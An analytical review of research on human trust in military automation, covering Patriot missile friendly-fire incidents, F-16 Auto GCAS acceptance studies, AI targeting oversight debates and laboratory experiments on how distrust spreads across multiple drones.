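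Crews doubted the missile icons on their screens. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Riggs reports that soldiers in Kuwait saw so many false missile tracks before the invasion that a battalion commander angrily demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but nobody had warned the units in Kuwait. After one crew shot down an Iraqi missile, a soldier said he had at first wondered whether it was real. There were hundreds of false tracks but only two mistaken shootdowns, so crews cannot have fired at every missile track they saw, although the software often corrected itself before they had to decide.

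White's death shows how much the available time mattered. According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, the battery that fired could have checked the target's speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. A second battery, about 100 miles south, then saw White's wingman displayed as a missile. It had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to examine the flight data. Both batteries belonged to the same battalion, so a difference in the Army's general training is unlikely to explain why only one fired.

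The next day, the battery that had fired had lost contact with its command centre when 15 missiles appeared on its screens at once. Its officers had authority to shoot but distrusted the display and held fire, either because the accident had lowered their trust or because 15 simultaneous missiles looked implausible. Either reason was fair grounds for caution and suggests that operators could still use their judgement when they had time. Riggs's account is hard to check because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

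The two shootdowns need somewhat different explanations. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire on a classification they had learned to trust, and the missing IFF reply also seemed to confirm it. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the officer had ordered only preparations and had not yet decided to fire, but the battery launched because it was in automatic mode. That launch reflects commanders' earlier decision to leave the batteries on automatic more than anyone's trust at that moment.

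After White's death, commanders moved the batteries to manual operation, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The Air Force also revoked the crews' authority to fire without its permission. The Patriots did not fire again during the invasion, so the absence of further friendly-fire shootdowns is little evidence that manual control worked better.

### AI targeting software in 2026

Armed forces now use AI to suggest targets for people to approve. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control. Their concern resembles Hawley's about Patriot, but their warning does not measure how operators behave. The hearing followed a deadly strike on a school in Iran that had drawn attention to the Pentagon's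 AI targeting plans, but this does not establish that AI selected the school or that anyone approved its suggestion without checking it.

Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High-Tempo Military Operations*, blames operators' reliance on faulty automated cues for the 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. He cites the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz as another example, attributing it to wrong coordinates from an aircraft's targeting system. Even if he is right about Kunduz, wrong coordinates are an equipment failure and do not show that an operator trusted AI too much.

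ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, so its risks are problems of design rather than of operators. Patriot's history supports the emphasis on design, but decisions made after a system enters service can evidently also make oversight better or worse. Commanders in Iraq changed how their batteries operated twice within two weeks, and the first change, putting launchers on standby, created a new way for an operator to make a mistake.

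To find out whether people overtrust targeting software, researchers would need to know what it suggested, how long reviewers spent on each suggestion, what they decided and which targets later proved to be wrong. They could learn more from comparing how often reviewers reject good and bad suggestions, particularly when reviewers have only a few seconds to decide, than from the approval rate alone. Reviewers should approve most suggestions if most are correct, so a high approval rate would not be enough to show overtrust.

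## F-16 pilots and the automatic ground collision avoidance system

Patriot crews had about a minute at most to decide whether to overrule their software, but F-16 pilots make their main decision about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) much earlier, when they leave it on or switch it off. The system, which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and hands control back. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on something else. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

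### Acting at the last moment

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system works. A computer locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path and compares it with the ground ahead. It also models an escape manoeuvre, in which the jet rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. When the aircraft is about 1.5 seconds from the last point at which this manoeuvre would clear the ground, the system carries it out. The pilot gets control back as soon as the danger has passed, and can override the system.

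The designers ranked avoiding a crash last of three priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. This order makes sense because pilots can switch off a system that annoys them, as they had done with older ground warning systems that gave needless alarms.

In 1997, engineers ran flight tests to find out how early an automatic recovery could begin without bothering pilots. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The tests showed that pilots would accept a recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment and would consider anything earlier a nuisance.

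This result ruled out a better warning system. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond reliably to a warning, so any warning early enough to work would come earlier than pilots want. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time and works even when the pilot is unconscious. But the same 1.5 seconds has to cover errors in the map, the sensors and the model of the manoeuvre. At 250 metres per second, a jet travels 375 metres in that time. Starting the recovery sooner would leave more room for error but would interrupt pilots more often.

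### Why it took thirty years

Development of the system began in 1984, but F-16 squadrons did not get it until 2014. Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, blame the delay on "fierce resistance" from pilots. Their other example is a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico in 2015. The disoriented crew had set up an automatic hover but engaged it far too late. Distrust could explain why they engaged it late, but so could their disorientation.

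Distrust also explains only part of the thirty-year delay. Niedober and colleagues report that the Air Force long treated the system as a support tool for other tests, that its funding ran out in 1996, and that Sweden then helped develop it. The programme recovered after the defence secretary ordered the services in 2003 to halve their accidents. A later study found that ground warning systems had not reduced crashes into the ground. The first version also worked in only some flight conditions and had no terrain map, so a pilot who distrusted it in the 1980s may have been right.

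Pilots' pride did play a part. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. A number of test pilots said the system would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. Lee and See found that operators who trust themselves more than a machine tend to keep manual control. That is often the right choice, but comparing the pilot's skill with the machine's is misleading here because the system is for moments when the pilot can't use that skill, and even an excellent pilot can black out.

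Some of the distrust stemmed from confusion about which system an aircraft had. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto GCAS had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft did not have the system. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS but had used a different system. The Air Force had fielded several systems with similar names, and opponents of the project may also have spread rumours. A pilot could therefore have judged another system accurately and still been wrong about Auto GCAS.

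### The test pilots and engineers

Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led the first studies between 2012 and 2014, as Lachance (2015) reports in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*. His team gave 15 experimental test pilots an online questionnaire, interviewed them, watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. All 15 had flown with the system and had a median of 2.5 years' experience with it.

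The pilots trusted the system mainly because it did not activate needlessly, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015). They had also seen it work repeatedly in tests, and its escape manoeuvre was one they would have flown themselves. Many liked the two arrowheads on the cockpit display, which move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the system takes over.

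Koltai and colleagues also report that pilots trusted the system more, even before flying with it, because they thought its engineers were competent. Pilots were also more willing to trust new technology if another pilot presented it to them. A good opinion of the engineers is reasonable evidence about their product if it is based on their earlier work. A fellow pilot's recommendation is more useful if that pilot has flown with the system than if he or she is simply persuasive.

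Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. The engineers said they felt responsible for the test pilots' lives and were especially meticulous because they were not the ones flying. They said their trust came from test data and that their first impressions of the system had little effect on it. Most engineers (80%) and most pilots (65%) were comfortable with a computer that did the whole job and then told the pilot what it had done.

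Both groups also plotted their trust against the system's capability on a graph where a diagonal line represented perfect calibration. The 11 pilots who completed the graph started below the line, trusting the system less than its capability warranted. They moved towards the line with experience but ended slightly below it, and the engineers did much the same. Koltai and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as healthy scepticism.

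The graph is poor evidence of calibration, however, because the pilots marked the capability they perceived. A pilot who wrongly believed that the system never failed, and trusted it completely, would have been exactly on the line. The graph therefore shows that the pilots' trust was consistent with their opinion of the system. The pilots could also see the line, so those who valued scepticism could place themselves just below it.

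One engineer who predicted the pilots' answers marked two points on the graph, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and another for trust that it would not interfere. Marking two points was better because a system could be good at one and bad at the other.

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop and test the system may have been biased in its favour. Their own team included Mark Skoog of NASA, who had worked on digital terrain maps for the system.

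### Pilots in ordinary squadrons

The Air Force sent out a larger survey in April 2015. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, analysed the answers of 142 operational fighter pilots. Trust was related to the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situations they flew in, much as in earlier research on automation. These relationships help explain why some pilots trusted the system more than others, but they do not show whether any pilot's trust matched the system's reliability.

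About 12% of the pilots, or roughly 17, had experienced an activation. The Air Force had credited the system with only one save by the time the survey went out, and only four by September 2016, according to *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016). Most of the 17 must therefore have experienced something other than a confirmed save. Some activations may have been demonstrations or needless interruptions, and others may have been close calls where the pilot would have recovered anyway. The remaining 88% had no activation of their own to judge the system by.

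For the four-year field study that followed, researchers planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho et al., 2017) reports the first year's results. Based on themes in what pilots told the researchers, it concludes that pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it appropriately. The pilots showed healthy scepticism, blamed faults on hardware and based their trust on the system's reliable performance, including the lives it had saved. Pilots also said that activations did not harm their reputations, which surprised the researchers.

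Blaming hardware can be sensible, because a broken sensor affects one aircraft until a mechanic replaces it, while a software error affects every aircraft with the same version. A pilot who learns that a sensor failed on one jet has little reason to doubt the system on another. But the pilot of the jet with the broken sensor has still lost the protection, and if sensors often break, the whole system is unreliable. Blaming hardware could also become a way to excuse every fault. Maintenance records could show whether hardware was really the cause, because a hardware fault should disappear after the repair and not turn up across the fleet at the same time.

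### What counts as appropriate trust

The most common reliability figure in work on Auto GCAS is 98%. In their test pilot study, Lyons and colleagues describe it both as the share of past incidents that the system was designed to prevent and as a reliability that pilots experienced in testing. These are different measures, because an analysis of past crashes can show that the system would have had time to act, but not how often maps, sensors and software will work in service.

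The flight tests are better evidence of performance. One programme included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If all 1,600 worked, they would rule out a failure rate above about 0.2% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of flying the testers planned.

Saves in service are the most convincing evidence, but they are also the scarcest. Lockheed Martin's undated page gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and the laboratory's earlier article, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The counts probably differ because the pages were written at different times. Twelve saves without a failure would rule out only failure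 rates above 22%.

The true record could be worse, because neither Lockheed Martin nor the laboratory says how many F-16s with the system have still crashed into the ground. The rumour of a failure that Koltai and colleagues investigated was false, but real failures may still have occurred. Needless activations are also hard to count. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* reports that the system "does not interfere very often" and that Lyons's team tries to identify when it does, so that its developers can improve it.

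Test performance and confirmed saves give pilots good reasons to trust the system, so it is plausible that they trust it appropriately. But most of the evidence concerns these reasons, not how closely pilots' trust matches the system's reliability. To measure that, researchers would also need pilots' forecasts of how many imminent crashes the system would prevent and how often it would interfere.

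Pilots need only a rough idea of the system's reliability to decide whether to leave it on. If it rarely interferes, they should leave it on whether it prevents 98% of crashes or 50%. A precise estimate matters much more if the system changes how they fly. If it prevents 98% of crashes, but pilots respond by flying so aggressively that they get into 50 times as many situations that would otherwise kill them, they would be no safer than before. If it prevents only 90%, a tenfold increase would cancel the benefit.

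Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system would change how they flew, and one said he had already flown lower more comfortably. The arrowheads could encourage lower flying by showing how close the ground is. Test pilots disagreed about whether the display should be on by default, and the first-year field study also found that it could change how operational pilots fly. Koltai and colleagues suggested a simulator experiment that would give the arrowheads to only some pilots and measure, among other things, how low each pilot flew. This would show overtrust more clearly than a questionnaire.

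### Learning from pilots who survived

Few pilots ever need the system, so most learn little about it from their own experience and have to rely on what others tell them. The best-known story is about a student pilot who blacked out during a hard turn while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. As his F-16 fell towards the ground, the system rolled it level and began to pull up. He regained consciousness and pulled harder. Other pilots can watch the recovery in a recording from the cockpit display.

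This story is much better evidence than squadron gossip because the recording shows that the pilot was not flying the aircraft when the recovery began, so it is hard to argue that he would have saved himself. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how an allied trainee who had survived a blackout visited the squadron that had tested the system. Meeting a survivor gives the testers a vivid reason to trust their work, but it adds no evidence if they have already seen the flight data.

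Survivors' stories are still a biased sample because pilots the system fails to save usually die and can't tell their squadrons what happened. Stories about needless activations are less biased because the pilot normally survives. Pilots who rely on word of mouth might therefore judge fairly well how often the system activates needlessly but overestimate how often it prevents a crash. Accident reports could correct that overestimate if squadrons discussed them as widely as the rescue videos.

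More pilots will soon fly with the system. Its F-16 version is being expanded and upgraded, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The US Navy will begin fitting it to the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to a 2026 report in Aviation Week, and Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Many of these pilots will have heard about the saves before they fly with the system. Researchers could record their expectations before those first flights, then see whether their trust changes with experience and with each upgrade.

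### Aircraft that fly themselves

Auto GCAS takes control for only a few seconds at a time. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied trust in a small two-seat plane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself while a safety pilot watched. They used about 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data, then estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated a threshold, the minimum trust they needed to leave the system in control.

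The threshold was low during taxiing, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. On take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the automation. Trust grew slowly in cruise, where the system held its course more precisely than the pilot did and gave a smoother ride. Earlier experience with ordinary autopilots probably increased the pilots' trust in this system.

Two observations suggest that reliance did not depend only on performance. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because they found the system's driving too gentle, although they thought it was safe. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, they accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automation was, even though they knew the automation had finer control. That looks like undertrust, but such movements are also more unpleasant for someone who isn't holding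 the controls.

The study can't establish how closely trust followed reliability. Participants reconstructed their trust up to several years later, partly from when the pilot had disengaged the system, so those estimates can't independently explain why the pilot disengaged it. Five of the seven co-authors worked for Ribbit, the company that developed the automation.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) collected trust ratings during simulated missions, so participants did not have to recall their trust afterwards. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed the system's confidence that each of five radar signals came from a real target. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the same tablet,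 which blinked if they had not entered a rating for 45 seconds. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good, or good at first, and 2.37 in the others. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly in the missions with better recommendations. Trust therefore varied with accuracy, at least when people got immediate feedback. F-16 pilots rarely get such feedback about Auto GCAS.

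Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy anchored people's trust, which changed little when accuracy changed later in a mission. The evidence for this is weaker. By their account, one mission had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, and another had three bad followed by two good, so people who just counted good recommendations would also have trusted the system more in the first mission. The paper also gives the order of recommendations differently in its design table and its results. A clearer test would use the same number of good recommendations in each mission and vary only their order.

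In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, older participants tended to trust technology slightly more, though the tendency was not statistically significant. This gives some reason to doubt what test pilots told Koltai and colleagues, that younger pilots who grew up with video games accept automation more readily. However, the pilots in the experiment were on average 17 years older than the other participants, so it could not separate age from flying experience.

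Everyone in that experiment rated the system as a whole. A pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft may also have to decide whether one aircraft's mistakes are a reason to distrust the rest. In *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, PsyPost describes a simulator study of this question with 13 experienced fighter pilots.

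## Laboratory experiments on stakes, team framing and one unreliable drone

Researchers at George Mason University in Virginia tested whether students' trust in a machine tracked its reliability before anyone tested this with fighter pilots. The US Air Force paid for their programme, which ran from December 2015 to May 2019. The programme also examined whether people treat a machine differently when they have more money to lose or when someone calls it a teammate. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes all the experiments, which Shaw led.

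In laboratory experiments, unlike studies of Patriot crews or F-16 squadrons, researchers can keep a machine's reliability constant, change something else and see whether trust changes. If it does, something other than reliability must be responsible.

### Money at stake

Shaw's team gave 30 people $50 each and asked them to keep enemy aircraft out of a no-fly zone in a seven-minute simulation. Each participant guarded one area with four drones, and an autonomous partner guarded the area next to it with four more. Anyone who scored below a set standard would lose $10 in one group and $40 in the other. The team chose $40 because earlier research suggested that people become averse to losses at about that amount.

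Participants could also shoot down enemies in the machine's area. Those with $40 at stake did so more often, which Shaw interprets as lower trust. He reports that they let fewer enemies into the no-fly zone but did not score significantly higher.

The scoring rules may explain how both can be true. Participants earned 50 points when the machine destroyed a red enemy in the machine's area but only 30 when they destroyed it themselves, and they lost 30 when it got through. Suppose the machine would have destroyed three out of four red enemies. A participant who left it alone would earn 3 × 50 − 30 = 120 points. A participant who stepped in and destroyed all four would also earn 4 × 30 = 120 points, even though one fewer enemy got through.

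The same rules determine when stepping in was worthwhile. If *p* is the chance that the machine will destroy a red enemy, a participant who is sure to hit it gains by intervening when:

*30 > 50p − 30(1 − p)*

This is true when *p* is below 75%. Orange enemies were worth half as many points, so the threshold for them is the same. The calculation ignores what happens in the participant's own area in the meantime, which would make intervening less attractive.

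Shaw suggests that people with more at stake may have relied on the machine too little and given themselves unnecessary work. That would be right if the machine destroyed well over 75% of the enemies, but he does not give its success rate. More enemies got through in the machine's area than in the participants' own, so some of their interventions may have been justified.

The design implies that the machine performed equally well for both groups. If so, its reliability cannot explain why people with $40 at stake intervened more than people with $10. The best plan for keeping the money was also the same for both groups. The $40 group may have trusted the machine less, or they may have tried harder. Interventions measure reliance, and Shaw gives no trust ratings from this experiment that could separate the two explanations.

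Satterfield's George Mason dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, reports two experiments on the same subject. People trusted automation less after seeing it fail in training, as they should if trust follows reliability. The results on whether higher risk lowers trust were mixed, so Shaw's finding about the stakes should be treated with some caution.

The experiment shows what people may do when they are more vulnerable themselves. It does not test shared risk, which helps soldiers trust one another in combat, because only the human stood to lose anything. A test of shared risk would have to put the machine's drones in danger too.

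### Calling the partner a teammate

In another experiment, 60 people played Strike Group Defender, a game that trains US Navy personnel to protect ships from missiles. Half believed their partner was a person, and a member of the research team sat at the next computer. The other half believed their partner was autonomous, and the next computer was on but unattended. Within each half, 15 people heard that the partner was a teammate and that they should aim for the best team performance. The other 15 heard that it was a tool they could direct or bypass.

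People who had heard "teammate" gave higher ratings on six of ten questionnaires, including those on trust, confidence and cohesion. Whether they thought the partner was a person or a machine made no significant difference. Their scores in the game did not differ significantly either, but with 30 people under each label, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in scores only if it was fairly large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

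This result shows trust rising while reliability stays the same only if the partner played equally well under both labels, and Shaw never says that it did. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it, because participants who were allowed to direct or bypass the partner could have changed what it did. If a researcher was playing as the partner, they might also have behaved differently with people who treated them as a tool. The similar scores are weak evidence that the partner played similarly, since they measure what both players achieved together.

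The ratings may also partly reflect the instructions. People who have just been told that their partner is a teammate can guess which answers fit when they are asked about shared goals and cohesion. A forecast of how many missiles the partner would stop would be harder to influence this way.

People can rate partners similarly but behave differently towards them. *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, 2017), the dissertation behind these experiments, reports that people communicated differently with human and autonomous partners.

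Using human partners throughout is one way to change only the label. In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, 46 teams completed a simulated task and then gave interviews. Every team member was human, but in two of the conditions people believed that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents. Themes in the interviews differed depending on what people believed about their team. This design rules out differences between human and machine abilities, but performance could still differ, because a person whose teammates treat them like software may get fewer messages and less help, and play worse as a result.

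### Building a team with a machine

Since the label had not improved scores, Shaw's team tried a stronger intervention with another 60 people. Half did an online exercise in which they set goals and clarified roles with their partner. The other half played a cooperative version of Tetris with their partner, so both groups had some practice at working together. Everyone then played the missile defence game, again with a partner they believed to be either a person or a machine.

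The people who had set goals and clarified roles gave higher ratings on nine of the ten questionnaires, including the trust questionnaire. They also did better on all three performance measures. This is more encouraging than the result for the teammate label because trust and performance rose together.

It is still unclear what the extra trust was tracking. Clear roles can make a team better without making either member more skilful. Suppose 20 missiles are coming and each partner has time to fire at 10 of them, with a 90% chance of hitting each one. If the partners divide the missiles between them, they will stop 18 on average. If each picks 10 at random, they will both fire at about five missiles and neither will fire at another five, so they will stop only about 14.

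A participant who saw the team stop 18 missiles could reasonably have more confidence in the team. But the partner's accuracy would not have changed, and a participant who thought it had improved might leave the partner to defend the ships alone and be disappointed. The trust questionnaire would need separate questions about the team and the partner to show which of them participants had come to trust.

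The partners may also not have been interchangeable. Scores differed significantly depending on whether people believed they were playing with a person or a machine, so either the partners played differently or people played differently with them. Shaw writes in the text that people with an autonomous partner did better, but according to a note beneath the results, those with a human partner did. Shaw does not say that the team held the partner's skill constant in this experiment either.

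Both groups had time to get familiar with the partner before the mission, but those who had discussed the job trusted it more than those who had played Tetris, which was unrelated to the mission. Because everyone had a warm-up, the experiment can't show whether playing Tetris together raised trust.

### One faulty drone among four

If a car's adaptive cruise control fails, the driver may lose trust in the cruise control alone or in the car's other automated systems as well. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) uses this example to distinguish component-specific trust, where the driver judges each system separately, from system-wide trust, where one system's failure lowers the driver's trust in the rest.

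David Keller and Stephen Rice tested which one people use. In their *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 participants watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice's 2010 article used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). Keller and Rice found that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

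With only two aids, the unreliable one made up half the system, so people had some reason to distrust the whole. Rice and his collaborators therefore tried four gauges, and later eight, with only one unreliable aid, and distrust still spread to the other aids. The four-gauge experiment had no tracking task, so people were not lumping the aids together merely because they were too busy. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did.

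After their work with gauges, Shaw's team had 161 students each supervise four simulated drones that flew to targets by themselves and labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. A student could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response, and the rest got neither.

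Students without this information rated the faulty drone and the three perfect ones about the same, and checked their photographs about equally often. Students with the information trusted each drone roughly in line with its accuracy, but it improved the students' performance only slightly. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of the drones may not stop one drone's errors from affecting how people use the others.

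A student who expected every drone to match their average accuracy of 92.5% would overtrust the faulty one by 22.5 percentage points and undertrust each of the others by 7.5. But when an uninformed student thought a vehicle was friendly and the drone labelled it an enemy, nothing confirmed who was right. The students also had to remember which drone had made each doubtful call. They may have rated all four similarly because they could not identify the faulty drone, not because they knew which it was and trusted the others less as a result. Shaw's team gave the accuracy figures and the feedback to the same people, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

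In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who were told how often a target-recognition system gave false alarms trusted it more than people who were not, but their trust did not depend on whether the false alarm rate was high or low. Similar trust at both rates could be accurate, because the researchers kept the system's overall reliability the same and changed only the kind of error it made. The result could also mean that people trust a system more when someone is open about its faults, whatever the faults are.

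### When distrust should spread

One machine's failure can be good evidence about another, though researchers usually treat system-wide trust as a bias. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Those who imagined the fault had less trust in the masks and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitors. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car, and a faulty fuel warning light lowered their trust in equipment such as the cruise control and antilock brakes.

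Such passengers may be reasoning well, because a fault in one device is evidence that the aircraft is badly maintained and that its other devices are faulty too. Suppose 10% of aircraft are badly maintained, and that each device has a fault on 10% of those aircraft but on only 1% of the others. The chance that the landing gear is faulty is 1.9%. After the masks drop by mistake, the chance that the aircraft is badly maintained rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance that the landing gear is faulty triples to 5.7%.

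Rice and colleagues also asked about age, income, experience with automation and much else, but only one answer predicted how far distrust would spread. People who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. This accounted for about a fifth of the variation in both surveys. It suggests a less sensible source of distrust, since a person's annoyance is not evidence about whether the landing gear works. Still, the feeling could come from past experience with badly maintained equipment, and people who imagine a fault may not react like those who live through one.

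Extending distrust from one drone to the others makes even more sense when the drones are identical, since copies of the same software should make the same mistakes. But in Shaw's experiment the researchers made one drone worse than the others that looked identical to it, so an uninformed student could reasonably but wrongly have assumed that they all had the same faults. Shaw accepts that judging machines separately may be more accurate only when they really differ, and suggests comparing four drones of one type with four different drones.

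### Students and fighter pilots

*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper) describes the later simulation with fighter pilots, which made that comparison. Each pilot flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four drones. In two scenarios nothing went wrong, and in the other four, one drone fell behind in formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the fault before a battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario they chose a drone to attack an important target, and afterward they rated their trust. Some scenarios used drones of a single type, called either "Snake" or "Lion", and others used two of each.

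*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that one drone's fault did not significantly lower the 13 pilots' trust in the others, which contradicts Keller and Rice's results. Mixing the types made no difference either. That is unsurprising if pilots were already judging each drone separately, since the different names then had no spread of distrust to prevent. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, also thought the mission might not have given pilots enough reason to care about the drones' types.

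The pilots' expertise is a plausible explanation. They had spent many hours in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, and presumably knew how to watch several aircraft at once and how much a lapse in formation matters. But they may also have differed from students in ways unrelated to skill. When Scielzo and Lin tested pilots and people with little or no flying experience in the same simulator, the pilots scored higher on general readiness to trust technology (3.96 out of 5, against 3.58).

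But the experiments differed in much more than who took part.

| | Students without accuracy information | Students with accuracy information | Fighter pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the faulty drone did | Mislabelled 30% of targets | Mislabelled 30% of targets | Fell behind in formation, then recovered |
| How people could identify it | By checking photographs | From accuracy figures and feedback | By spotting it, or from the battle manager |
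| Trust in the drones | About the same for all four | Lower for the faulty one | No significant loss of trust in the others |

The pilots always found out which drone had failed. The informed students had much the same information, and they too could tell the drones apart. Knowing which drone failed may therefore be enough, even without flying experience. But the informed students' performance still showed some of the earlier pattern, and in Rice's four-gauge experiment distrust spread even when participants had information about the aids. Expertise could still help people turn accurate trust into good decisions.

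The pilots also faced a milder fault. Their drone corrected itself, and its lapse did not involve identifying targets, whereas the students' drone kept getting its main job wrong. A pilot could reasonably see one slow drone as no reason to doubt the others. If a drone had attacked a friendly vehicle, even an expert might have grounded all four until someone found the cause.

The baselines also differed. Shaw compared students who had a faulty drone with other students who never saw one, whereas each pilot flew six scenarios, four with a fault and two without. If a fault in an early scenario lowered a pilot's trust in every drone from then on, trust would also be low in later scenarios without faults, and comparing the two kinds of scenario would hide this effect. Scielzo and Lin give some reason to doubt that this happened, because trust seemed to start afresh with each mission in their simulator.

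The pilots' choice of a drone for the final attack also reveals little about whether distrust of the faulty drone spread to the others. A pilot who had lost some trust in all four drones, but the most in the faulty one, would still choose one of the other three. To detect the spread, researchers could give pilots the option of making the attack themselves and see whether they do so more often after one drone has failed.

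The study of pilots was also small. If one drone's fault lowered trust in the others by an average of half a point on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of one point across pilots, a simple comparison with 13 pilots would have only about a 38% chance of finding a significant difference. Lyons told Dolan that the study needed to be repeated with other people and in other settings.

The pilot simulation is good evidence that distrust does not always spread, and that results from experiments with students and gauges may not apply to a cockpit. It does not show that expertise prevents the spread. To test that, researchers would need to give pilots and students the same drones, faults and information.

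### Swift trust in a new robot

In all these experiments people had at least a little time to observe the machines. Firefighters at a collapsed building, or soldiers in a unit assembled for a single operation, may have to work with a robot they have never seen. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, apply the idea of swift trust to such teams. They draw on a 2024 experiment by Milivojevic and colleagues on how swift trust develops in situations such as a search by firefighters who each operate more than one robot. Webb and Hunt note that few experiments with real mobile robots have gone beyond one person and one machine.

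People in this position use what Webb and Hunt call imported information, meaning beliefs they bring to the team from elsewhere. A firefighter with no experience of a robot model might still trust it because the fire service supplied it. This is category-based trust, and it can be well founded. Suppose 60% of the robots on the market are good enough for the job, and the service's tests pass 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A robot that passes then has an 82% chance of being good enough. If the service instead bought whatever was cheapest, its choice of a robot would be much weaker evidence that the robot was good enough, but a firefighter who didn't know how the service chose its robots might trust it just as much.

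People can also import beliefs from the wrong category. Webb and Hunt give the example of someone who imagines a search robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it actually repeats a simple cycle of observing and acting. A dog handler might expect the robot to come back when it is lost, or to keep looking for a person it has heard.

Webb and Hunt recommend "trust priming" before a mission, which includes explaining how a robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. They cite an experiment in which information about a chatbot changed how trustworthy and effective people thought it was. This shows that priming works, but also why it is risky, since a briefing can raise trust in a poor robot as easily as in a good one. A briefing on a robot's likely failures should calibrate trust better than one meant to build confidence.

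They also propose adjusting how much trust a task requires. If a team doubts that a robot can search a stairwell alone, an operator can steer it by remote control, so the robot can still be useful while trust stays low. They call the aim "satisficing", or keeping trust good enough for the task. This approach suits emergencies, because nobody has time to measure a robot's reliability precisely. However, it depends on someone noticing when trust is too high, and a team that feels comfortable with an unreliable robot has no obvious reason to take over the controls.

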